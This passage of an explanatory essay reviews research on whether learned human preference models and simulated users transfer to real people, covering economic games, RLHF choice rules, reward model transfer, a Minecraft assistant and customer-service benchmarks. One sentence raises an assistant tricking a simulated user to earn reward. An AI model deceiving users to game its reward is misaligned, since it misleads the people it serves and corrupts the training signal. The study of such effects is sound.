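Suppose the true correlation between generosity in a game and in daily life is 0.5. If one play of the game has a reliability of 0.5 and one everyday act has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16. That is close to the review's average, so the low average doesn't rule out a fairly strong link.

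Repeating the measurements reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, the average of *k* measurements has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Seven plays of the game would raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.88, and 14 days of everyday behaviour would raise the reliability of that measure from 0.2 to about 0.78. The observed correlation would then be about 0.41. Navarro-Martínez and Wang ran a similar study in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They tracked people's helpful behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more days and more rounds.

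Noise can't explain everything, though. Donations in the square correlated at 0.65 with the fourth version of the dictator game, so by the formula their reliability must have been at least 0.65², or about 0.42. Yet similar donations correlated at only 0.21 with the standard game. If the standard game had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be no more than about 0.46. The game would still measure a useful disposition, but much of what determined people's donations would be unrelated to it.

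Averaging also treats the effects of context as noise. Suppose Alice gives to a collector on Monday but refuses on Thursday, the day before her rent is due. A psychologist measuring her general generosity can reasonably average the two days, but an assistant deciding whether to donate for her on Thursday needs to know how upcoming rent affects her giving. So the more successful results from combined measures support the claim that people have dispositions, but they are less useful for any particular decision.

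### Changing only the name of a game

One well-known experiment changed only the name of a game. It used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross told some American students that they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and others that the same game was the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game. Acquaintances had picked out the students beforehand as especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who didn't. A similar experiment with Israeli pilots gave the same pattern.

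The name might have changed how much the players wanted to cooperate, or what they expected of each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in *Social framing effects* (2012) by calling the game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name affected choices when both players moved at the same time, but not when one moved after the other. This supports the expectations explanation, because a player who has seen the other's move doesn't have to guess it. It also supports the missing-variable view of preferences, since what looks like an arbitrary effect of wording may come from a fact the players care about, which is what the other person is likely to do.

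A program that learned from the Wall Street Game alone would underestimate how cooperative the same population was in the Community Game. Levitt and List mention similar effects from calling the other players "partners" or "opponents", and from asking people to "contribute" or "allocate" money.

Other details of an experiment can matter as much as its wording. List describes a 2023 project in which researchers randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A model fitted to data from one game therefore also reflects many design choices that the game's designer may have thought unimportant.

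### Moral choices with real consequences

A participant in a simulated task usually knows that nobody will get hurt. To find out whether this matters, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave people a real moral dilemma in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other just one. They believed the five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. In fact no mouse received a shock.

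Faced with the cages, 84% of participants pressed the button. In a separate group who only read about the situation, 66% said they would. The hypothetical answers correctly predicted that most people would press it, but the readers were about twice as likely to refuse.

Participants' answers to a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. This is limited evidence about simulation because the standard dilemmas were mostly about sacrificing people, and someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but be willing to shock one mouse to spare five. The answers did predict some aspects of how participants experienced the real decision, including how uncomfortable they felt.

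In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas* (2014), Indrajeet Patil and colleagues gave people the same dilemmas as text and as virtual scenes on a computer. Many participants sacrificed one person to save several in the virtual scene after judging it wrong in the text version. A more vivid simulation can change people's choices, but the experiment can't show whether those choices are closer to what they would do in real life, because nobody could ethically run the real version.

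### Economies in virtual worlds

Online games avoid some of the problems of laboratory experiments because people play them for months, for their own reasons, with friends and rivals they know. In 2010 the communication researcher Dmitri Williams proposed using such games to study society, provided that researchers first establish which behaviours in the virtual world correspond to behaviours outside it. He called this the mapping principle. Under this principle, researchers who found that players trade as people do elsewhere couldn't assume the same of trust or risk-taking.

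In *As Real as Real?* (2009), Castronova, Williams and colleagues tested whether a game's economy behaves like a real one. They used transaction records from the fantasy game EverQuest II to calculate production, prices and the money supply, much as economists do for a country. These figures moved together in ways that ordinary economic theory predicts.

During the study, the company opened a new copy of the EverQuest II world with the same rules but different players. Its economy soon looked almost exactly like those of the existing copies. This is impressive evidence that researchers can predict averages in a virtual world, but it also suggests that the averages depend heavily on the rules. If different groups of players produce nearly the same economy, researchers can learn little from the economy about how the groups differ. They can learn even less about whether a player who hoards gold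 in the game saves money at home, which they would have to check by following the same person in both places.

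## Whether a learned preference model carries from one task to another

A preference model learned in one setting can go wrong in another even if people behave consistently in both, because it may have inferred the wrong preferences from their choices in the first. What it infers depends on its choice rule, which is its assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

### Two rules for judging a clip

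Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up its rewards, a total known as the partial return. For a clip σ with *n* steps,

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

where *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ.

The main rival is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

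Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward a player could expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the most they could expect if they began with action *a*. A clip made up entirely of best decisions has a regret of zero. In a game without chance, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[\text{partial return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\big]$$

Unlike partial return, regret depends on how good a position the clip ends in. The Bradley–Terry formula can predict choices from either quantity, with a minus sign in front of regret.

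Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the two rules using a delivery game in which the player drives a van around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game.

Suppose the van starts four moves from the goal. On one path it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on the third. On the other it makes three moves towards the goal.

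| Path | Score during the clip | Best score still to come | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the coin | −2 | 43 | 41 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 49 | 46 | 0 |

The best possible total from the start is 50 − 4 = 46. Under partial return, the coin path is ahead by 1, so about 73% of people should prefer it. Under regret, the other path is ahead by 5, so more than 99% should prefer that one.

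Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and a second shows a car swerving away from a wall with only a scrape. The first clip ends before the car loses any points, so it has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably still prefer the second.

### Which rule fits people better

Knox and colleagues explained the rewards to people as dollars the delivery company gained or lost, and let them practise driving. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game or not paid attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

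They measured the fit with the same kind of loss that Christiano and colleagues used for training, where lower is better. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to a typical probability, for the choices people actually made, of 50% under random guessing, 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. Regret fits better than partial return but still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

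Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. This is good evidence that they considered the position at the end of a clip as well as the score.

The researchers then used the choices to train programs. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, programs based on the regret rule learned to play almost perfectly more often than those based on the partial return rule. With about 180 or more, both kinds played almost perfectly every time, although the regret programs usually scored slightly higher. So the choice of rule matters most when data is scarce, at least in a game this small.

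### What a program learns under the wrong rule

A program that assumes people judge by partial return can learn the wrong reward even when they do. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two totals, and adding the same constant to the reward for every step leaves that gap unchanged when the clips are equally long. A penalty of 1 per move and a reward of 1 per move therefore fit the comparisons equally well. But with a reward of 1 per move, a van does best by driving forever and never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues had to collect extra comparisons that included clips ending early. Without them, programs that assumed partial return did worse than a van moving at random.

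Rankings of outcomes may also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Imagine a choice between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who judges only by results and never makes a mistake will rank a clip of the win above the safe option, and the safe option above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

If people judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program mistakes the quality of a decision for the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024). With unlimited data, the program learns the advantage of each action, which is how far it falls short of the best one:

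$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$$

The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. A program that maximises advantages as if they were rewards will therefore still choose the best actions. This helps explain why training under the partial return rule has worked well in practice even though the rule describes people poorly.

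It is less reassuring for transfer, because the last expression in the formula is the altered reward function that Rawat and Rust describe, with *V*\* in place of *h*. That function leads to the right behaviour until the environment changes.

In the delivery game, for example, an ordinary move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2, because it incurs a penalty of 1 and adds another move to the journey. If the program attaches these numbers to positions on the map and someone then moves the goal to the other side of town, a van guided by them will still drive to the old location. The actual rewards, a small penalty for each move and 50 for arriving, would work on both maps.

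The two rules are harder to tell apart in chatbot training, where people usually compare single answers and the training treats each answer as the end of the conversation. In a longer conversation, the rules can favor different answers. If Alice asks for a necklace and the assistant asks whether she has paid her rent, the question achieves nothing immediately but may be the best decision. In the same 2024 paper, Knox and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to interpret what chatbots learn from comparisons as advantage. That interpretation avoids the assumption that later turns don't matter.

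### Changing people's answers without changing the goal

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule that a program assumes, whereas researchers usually look for the rule that best describes people. They used the delivery game again, taught everyone its rewards, and then changed how they asked for preferences.

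In one experiment, researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice comparisons with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

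The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule. In each pair, the first percentage is for the control group and the second is for the group that the researchers were steering towards that rule.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
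| Taught the rule, then switched to a second game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures and teaching the rules both had clear effects. Changing the question made answers match partial return more closely but had no detectable effect on how well they matched regret.

The second game had a spaceship instead of a van, and different rewards: −5 for each move, +3 for a gold nugget and −100 for a crash. People who had learned to judge by partial return in the delivery game kept doing so in the spaceship game, but training in regret made no difference there.

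Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On a seven-point scale, those trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. The regret group was also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned. Another explanation is that there was less room for improvement, since almost 73% of the control group's answers already matched regret.

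In the control groups, which received no training in a rule, about 70% of answers matched regret in the delivery game and 73% did in the space game. This is modest evidence that a choice rule can carry over between similar games. But in the experiment with displayed figures, only 56% of the control group's answers matched regret. That experiment used different clips and asked "Which shows better behavior?", so the rule people seem to follow may depend on how researchers measure it.

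The groups had only nine or ten people each. The statistical tests count hundreds of individual answers, which makes the results look more certain than they would if each person counted once. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the main training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 in the group trained in regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

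### What teaching the rewards leaves out

These experiments are possible because the researchers set the value of each move, coin and crash and teach people those values. Without them, nobody could calculate a clip's partial return or regret, so the researchers couldn't check which rule a person's answer matches.

But the participants were told to judge by a specific goal, making money for an imaginary delivery company. The experiments show how people use a goal they have just learned to choose between clips, but can't establish whether they would follow the same rule when choosing by their own preferences.

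The rule is also much harder to identify when the rewards are unknown. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the path towards the coin in the example where the van starts four moves from the goal. They may value the coin at 1 and judge by partial return. But people who judge by regret would also choose the coin path 73% of the time if they valued the coin at 7 and the van could collect it only once. The best plan would then be to fetch the coin first, for a total of 47, while three moves towards the goal would lead to at most 46. The coin path would therefore have a regret of 0 and the other path a regret of 1.

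An assistant should fetch the coin in the second case but not in the first. More comparisons could help distinguish between the two explanations, but with a real person's preferences there is no list of true values to check the answer against.

People may also follow a rule they don't fully accept. Those trained in partial return gave answers that matched it about three-quarters of the time. But when the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged only 4.2 out of 7. The average for regret was 6.3. A program trained on the partial-return group's answers would learn partly from what the researchers had taught them to say.

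Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that human feedback is better treated as answers to a survey than as direct observations of stable preferences. They cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. This casts doubt on the idea that one choice rule will transfer everywhere, because the same person might use different rules when rating clips and when shopping.

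### Moving rewards from one kind of text to another

Even if the choice rule is good enough, the rewards that a program learned in one domain might be wrong in the next. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) tried to make rewards carry over from a domain where people have compared answers to one where they haven't.

The DIAL method uses labelled comparisons from the first domain and unlabelled text from the second. It trains one part of the program to tell the two kinds of text apart and another to learn rewards from the labelled comparisons. At the same time, it adjusts the language model's internal representations to make the two kinds of text as hard as possible to distinguish. This is meant to make the rewards depend on features that both domains share.

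They also prove a limit on the error in the new domain:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

Here ε_T is the reward model's error in the new domain and ε_S is its error in the old one. *W*₁ measures the distance between the two kinds of text, and *K* limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. If the model does well in the old domain and represents the two domains similarly, it should also do well in the new one.

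The proof measures both errors against the same true reward function, so it assumes that what counts as a good answer doesn't change between domains. That assumption is in doubt for everyday preferences. If Alice wants the necklace when she has paid her rent but not when she hasn't, making the two situations look more alike to the program will make its predictions worse.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer. The last column shows how well a model trained on labels from the new domain did. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last row gives rank correlation with human scores.

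| Transfer | Without DIAL | With DIAL | Trained on labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Tidy text to messy internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short pieces of argument to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the new languages. The researchers made the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by machine-translating Reddit posts and keeping the original preferences, and the tidy text was a rewritten version of the messy posts. These tests changed the wording but not the preferences, so they show only that rewards can carry over to a new language or style.

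The training and test tasks differed more in the essay test. The model learned from ratings of passages such as a thesis or a rebuttal, then had to score whole student essays. DIAL helped a little, though one simpler method did slightly better on the same measure, and both fell far short of a model trained on essay scores. Ratings of individual passages may not contain enough information about the other qualities that make a whole essay good.

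Wu and Choudhury also show how a model can learn the wrong rule without making any mistakes in training. They gave it sets of five foods and asked for the odd one out. If every training set contains four fruits and one other food, "choose whatever isn't a fruit" always works. Ordinary reward models trained this way often did no better than chance on other categories, where the sets might contain no fruit. DIAL did much better after seeing unlabelled sets from those categories, but they warn that it could still learn "not fruit" if the new data varied too little.

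### Reward models outside their training data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three separate datasets of judgments about which of two answers is more helpful. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on one dataset at a time, then tested it on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
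|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model did best on the dataset it was trained on, but all of them stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on HelpSteer3 had the biggest drop, losing 18 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful. Only part of that drop is a failure to transfer, because even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored just 72.6% there. The gap between those two models on Anthropic Helpful, about 12 points, is a fairer measure. Across all the datasets and models in the study, including some about harmlessness, the gap between a transferred model and one trained on the test dataset averaged 5.2 points.

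The cause of the gap isn't clear. Preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and the people who labelled them followed different procedures. UltraFeedback's labels come from the language model GPT-4, not people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. The models may have learned habits of style that don't carry over, or "helpfulness" may mean different things in different datasets.

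Some of the ability that carries over may come from the language model's earlier training on text. In another experiment, Le and colleagues trained the large model on labels from a smaller one and penalised it for moving too far from its original internal representations. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, this raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. But when they repeated the test with a different family of language models, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.8%.

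Other tests suggest that high scores on familiar data are a poor guide to performance on new data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models mostly on prompts that earlier evaluations had not used. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new test is also meant to be harder, so the drop exaggerates how badly the models transfer.

### One task, several preferences

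Most of these tests assume that each pair has one better answer. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can change their ranking of answers when the user's needs change. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four answers in different styles, then four versions of the request, each describing a situation that suited a different answer.

One task was to define armed robbery. A good reward model should rank a short, formal answer higher for someone who needs a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one higher for someone explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

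Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best accuracy was 70% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% at picking the right answer out of four, where guessing would give 25%. So the models take some account of the situation, but with four answers to choose from, even the best one was wrong about half the time.

The task design determines which answer counts as correct. Language models wrote the requests and answers and did most of the quality control, while people checked a random 20% of the tasks. Real users might sometimes disagree about which answer suits them, so the results are a better measure of whether a reward model can follow a stated need than of whether it can predict a particular person's choice.

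This problem is in one respect easier than the one Alice's assistant faces. Each request describes the situation that should change the ranking, whereas Alice doesn't mention her rent when she asks for a necklace, so the reward model only has to use information it already has.

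## Whether assistants trained on simulated people help real ones

An assistant could learn about Alice's rent by working with her, but it might make many mistakes with her money first. Learning by trial and error can take thousands of attempts, and few people would put up with that, so researchers often let assistants practise on simulated people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reasons: simulated users are cheap, unlimited in number, and can't be harmed by a half-trained assistant.

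An assistant trained on simulated people can fail with real people for two reasons. Real people may have different goals from the simulated ones, or they may pursue the same goals differently. Most experiments so far have tested only the second possibility, because they give the real and simulated people the same goals.

### Helping to build a house

In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the house that only the player can see is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The game takes place in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. The player and the assistant move around the grid, placing and breaking blocks, and share a reward for each step:

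$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

Here θ is the target house, *s* is the structure before the step and *s′* is the structure after it. The distance *d* is the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to finish the house. Placing a correct block earns 1 point, and placing a wrong one loses 1 point because someone will have to remove it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong. Placing a block with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, while standing still earns 0. The shared reward also depends on the player's actions, which makes it hard for the assistant to work out the effect of its own.

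Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in everything the player and the assistant have done so far and makes four predictions:

- which kind of block belongs at each position
- what the player will do next
- how much reward is still to come
- which of the assistant's actions are most promising

During training, the program can check the first two predictions against the real target and the player's next action.

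The assistant then plans by tree search, a technique it takes from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It tries out an action in simulation, samples a likely response from the player, and continues for several steps. It repeats this many times, spending most of its effort on the actions that look best. AlphaZero always knows what counts as winning, but this assistant doesn't know the target, so it averages the reward over its guesses:

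$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} \hat{p}(\theta)\,R(\theta)$$

where *p̂*(θ) is the probability it gives to each possible house. If it is 70% sure that a position needs a wooden block, placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is only 40% sure, the block is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the player's actions reveal more.

In tests with a simulated player, the best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the number of times the player placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

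### How to simulate a player

These results depend on how the simulated player behaves, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of making one. Two used only the reward, producing programs that knew the target house and learned to build it efficiently. One of these programs also made some random errors, much as the Bradley–Terry rule assumes people do.

Other simulated players learned by imitation from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. The researchers also combined the two approaches by adding tree search to a program trained by imitation, so that it planned ahead but stayed close to what people tend to do.

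The second column of the table shows the typical probability each program assigned to a real person's next action. The last two columns show how much of the house was complete after 3 and 20 minutes.

| Simulated player | Probability of the real action | After 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 1 in 200,000 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward only, with search (AlphaZero) | 1 in 900 | 82% | 100% |
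| Imitation | 15% | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 14% | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

The PPO player predicted people's actions worse than a random guess among the game's slightly more than 20,000 possible actions, even though it had exact information about what people were trying to build. It often assigned high probability to actions that people didn't take. People can build a house in many sensible orders, and they are also slow and make mistakes, so even a perfect model of someone's goal may be little help in predicting what they will do next.

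The assistants trained with the reward-only players did worst when paired with other simulated players, and those trained with the players that combined imitation and search generally did best. Laidlaw and colleagues used a player that combined both methods to train the assistant they tested on people.

### Sixteen real players

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced Minecraft player, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant was which.

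Players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high, a player could break one or two of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

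This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a simulated player and then help real ones. The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the imitation-trained assistant was first trained on 10,000 simulated sessions and then had only nine recorded sessions of an expert helper to learn from. Its low rating may reflect a shortage of examples more than a weakness of imitation.

The study couldn't test whether the assistant would cope with goals that people choose for themselves. The player's screen showed the target house as a blueprint of translucent blocks. The designs came from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, but the players in this study hadn't chosen them, and they had no reason to doubt the plan or opportunity to drop it.

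Players in this game never change their minds about what to build, so the assistant trained in it sees corrections that are unusually easy to interpret. If a player breaks a block in the wall, the assistant can infer that the block probably isn't in the blueprint. Someone building their own house might break the same block because they have decided to add a window, or because they are tired of the house and want to start again.

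### From building houses to answering requests

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. Messages would replace the blocks, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. A language model would read the description and play the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. The assistant would see only the messages. At the end, another language model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

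They expect this to encourage assistants to ask questions, because the assistant starts out uncertain about the task and is rewarded at the end of the conversation. It should also make deception less rewarding, because tricking the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge. But the judge can only take into account what is in the description. If the description says that Alice wants a diamond necklace but leaves out her rent, an assistant that buys the necklace gets full marks.

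*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea. Its assistant, REVOIR, needs no extra training. It lists several things the user might mean, estimates how likely each one is, and simulates what would happen if it asked a question or acted immediately. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after subtracting the burden on the user.

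Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone wants oat milk in their omelette and a 40% chance that they want cow's milk. The right milk is worth 1 and the wrong milk 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Using oat milk without asking is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake afterwards, which also subtracts 0.1, using oat milk without asking is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, slightly more than asking first. A mistake with a $2,000 necklace would usually be much harder to correct.

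In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's hidden preferences with about a fifth as many questions as an assistant specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. But language models or scripted programs played the users in these tests, and each user's preferences stayed the same throughout. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a test with real people as an important next step.

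The same gap appears in newer work. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that every assistant trained by reinforcement learning with simulated users did better than the original assistant, but the test used a language model to check the assistants' answers against a list of requirements. Such a test can show that an assistant has improved by that model's standard, but people might not notice any improvement.

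### Assistants tested on 283 people

Suh and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of one small language model, each with a different simulated user but otherwise in the same way. In each practice conversation, the simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation, such as making a piece of text more concise. The goal was hidden from the assistant but shown to two language models, which then scored the assistant from 0 to 10.

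The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. A second version began with a real person's opening message, and a third had an assigned personality, such as an impatient one. For the fourth, the researchers trained a language model to imitate the user's side of real conversations from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot logs.

The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one. In the first test, language models judged answers to requests from real conversations. In the second, people chatted with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

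| Simulated user in training | Wins according to language models | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a person | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Model playing a person with a set personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In people's judgments, training with the simplest simulated user made no detectable difference. Training with the simulated user that imitated real messages helped, although a 58% win rate is a modest advantage. The assistant trained this way also won 57.3% of comparisons against the one trained with the simplest user.

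The first assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own training partner, and from 61.1 to 73.0 with a simulated user trained on a separate set of real conversations. With people, it won no more often than chance. Testing it only with its training partner would therefore have overstated its improvement. The assistant had apparently learned to handle a very cooperative partner, and much of that skill didn't help with anyone else. The assistant trained on realistic messages scored 88.7 and 82.8 in the same two simulated tests.

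When Suh and colleagues used larger and newer models to play the user, the resulting assistants weren't significantly better. Larger models did help when they had first learned from real users' messages. As judged by language models, the trained assistant's win rate against the original was 67.9% with a simulated user of 7 billion parameters and 75.0% with one of 32 billion. Naous, Laban and colleagues had already found in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that language models built to be assistants make poor simulated users, and that assistants performed worse when the simulated user was more realistic.

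In both the Minecraft experiments and Suh and colleagues' study, assistants were more useful when the simulated people they were trained on had learned from records of real behaviour. Suh and colleagues' assistants had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for bigger systems.

Their study also comes closer to ordinary life than the Minecraft one. Participants picked something to write from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered questions about what they had in mind, so they could bring some preferences of their own. But they were still writing for a study, and they judged the responses during the conversation, so their judgments don't show whether they would have wanted to publish the blog post.

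### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers also use simulated people to test finished assistants. In τ-bench, a well-known test, an AI agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays a customer whose written instructions might be to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and, in some tasks, gives the customer the right information.

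Wang, Geng and colleagues noted in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) that few researchers had compared simulated users directly with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues later made that comparison on a large scale in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role with the same agent.

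The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers. The simulated customers made the tasks easier by giving complete information at the start and rarely expressing annoyance. The table shows the share of customer messages that had each feature, for people and for one of the models, GPT-4o.

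| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues told a model about these differences to make it act more like a person. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. The trial used only 50 tasks and one prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

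Training on human data wasn't enough here either. Four of the 31 models had special training in simulating users or writing like people, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the complicated instructions. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. These results don't contradict those of Suh and colleagues, whose simulated users had simpler goals. A convincing simulated customer has to write like a person and also keep track of an order number, a budget and a preferred delivery date, and a small model may manage only one of these two tasks.

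Language models also tended to rate the agent more generously than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. That is mildly encouraging for the proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the judge considers only whether the task is complete.

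The automatic score also often differed from people's judgments. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. τ-bench counts only one final state of the database as a success, but a customer may be happy with another solution, or may accept that company policy rules out what they asked for.

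### Errors in both directions

A test with simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers.

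The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five times with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Across all six levels, from zero to five simulated successes, its success rates with the simulated customer and with Americans differed by an average of 15 percentage points.

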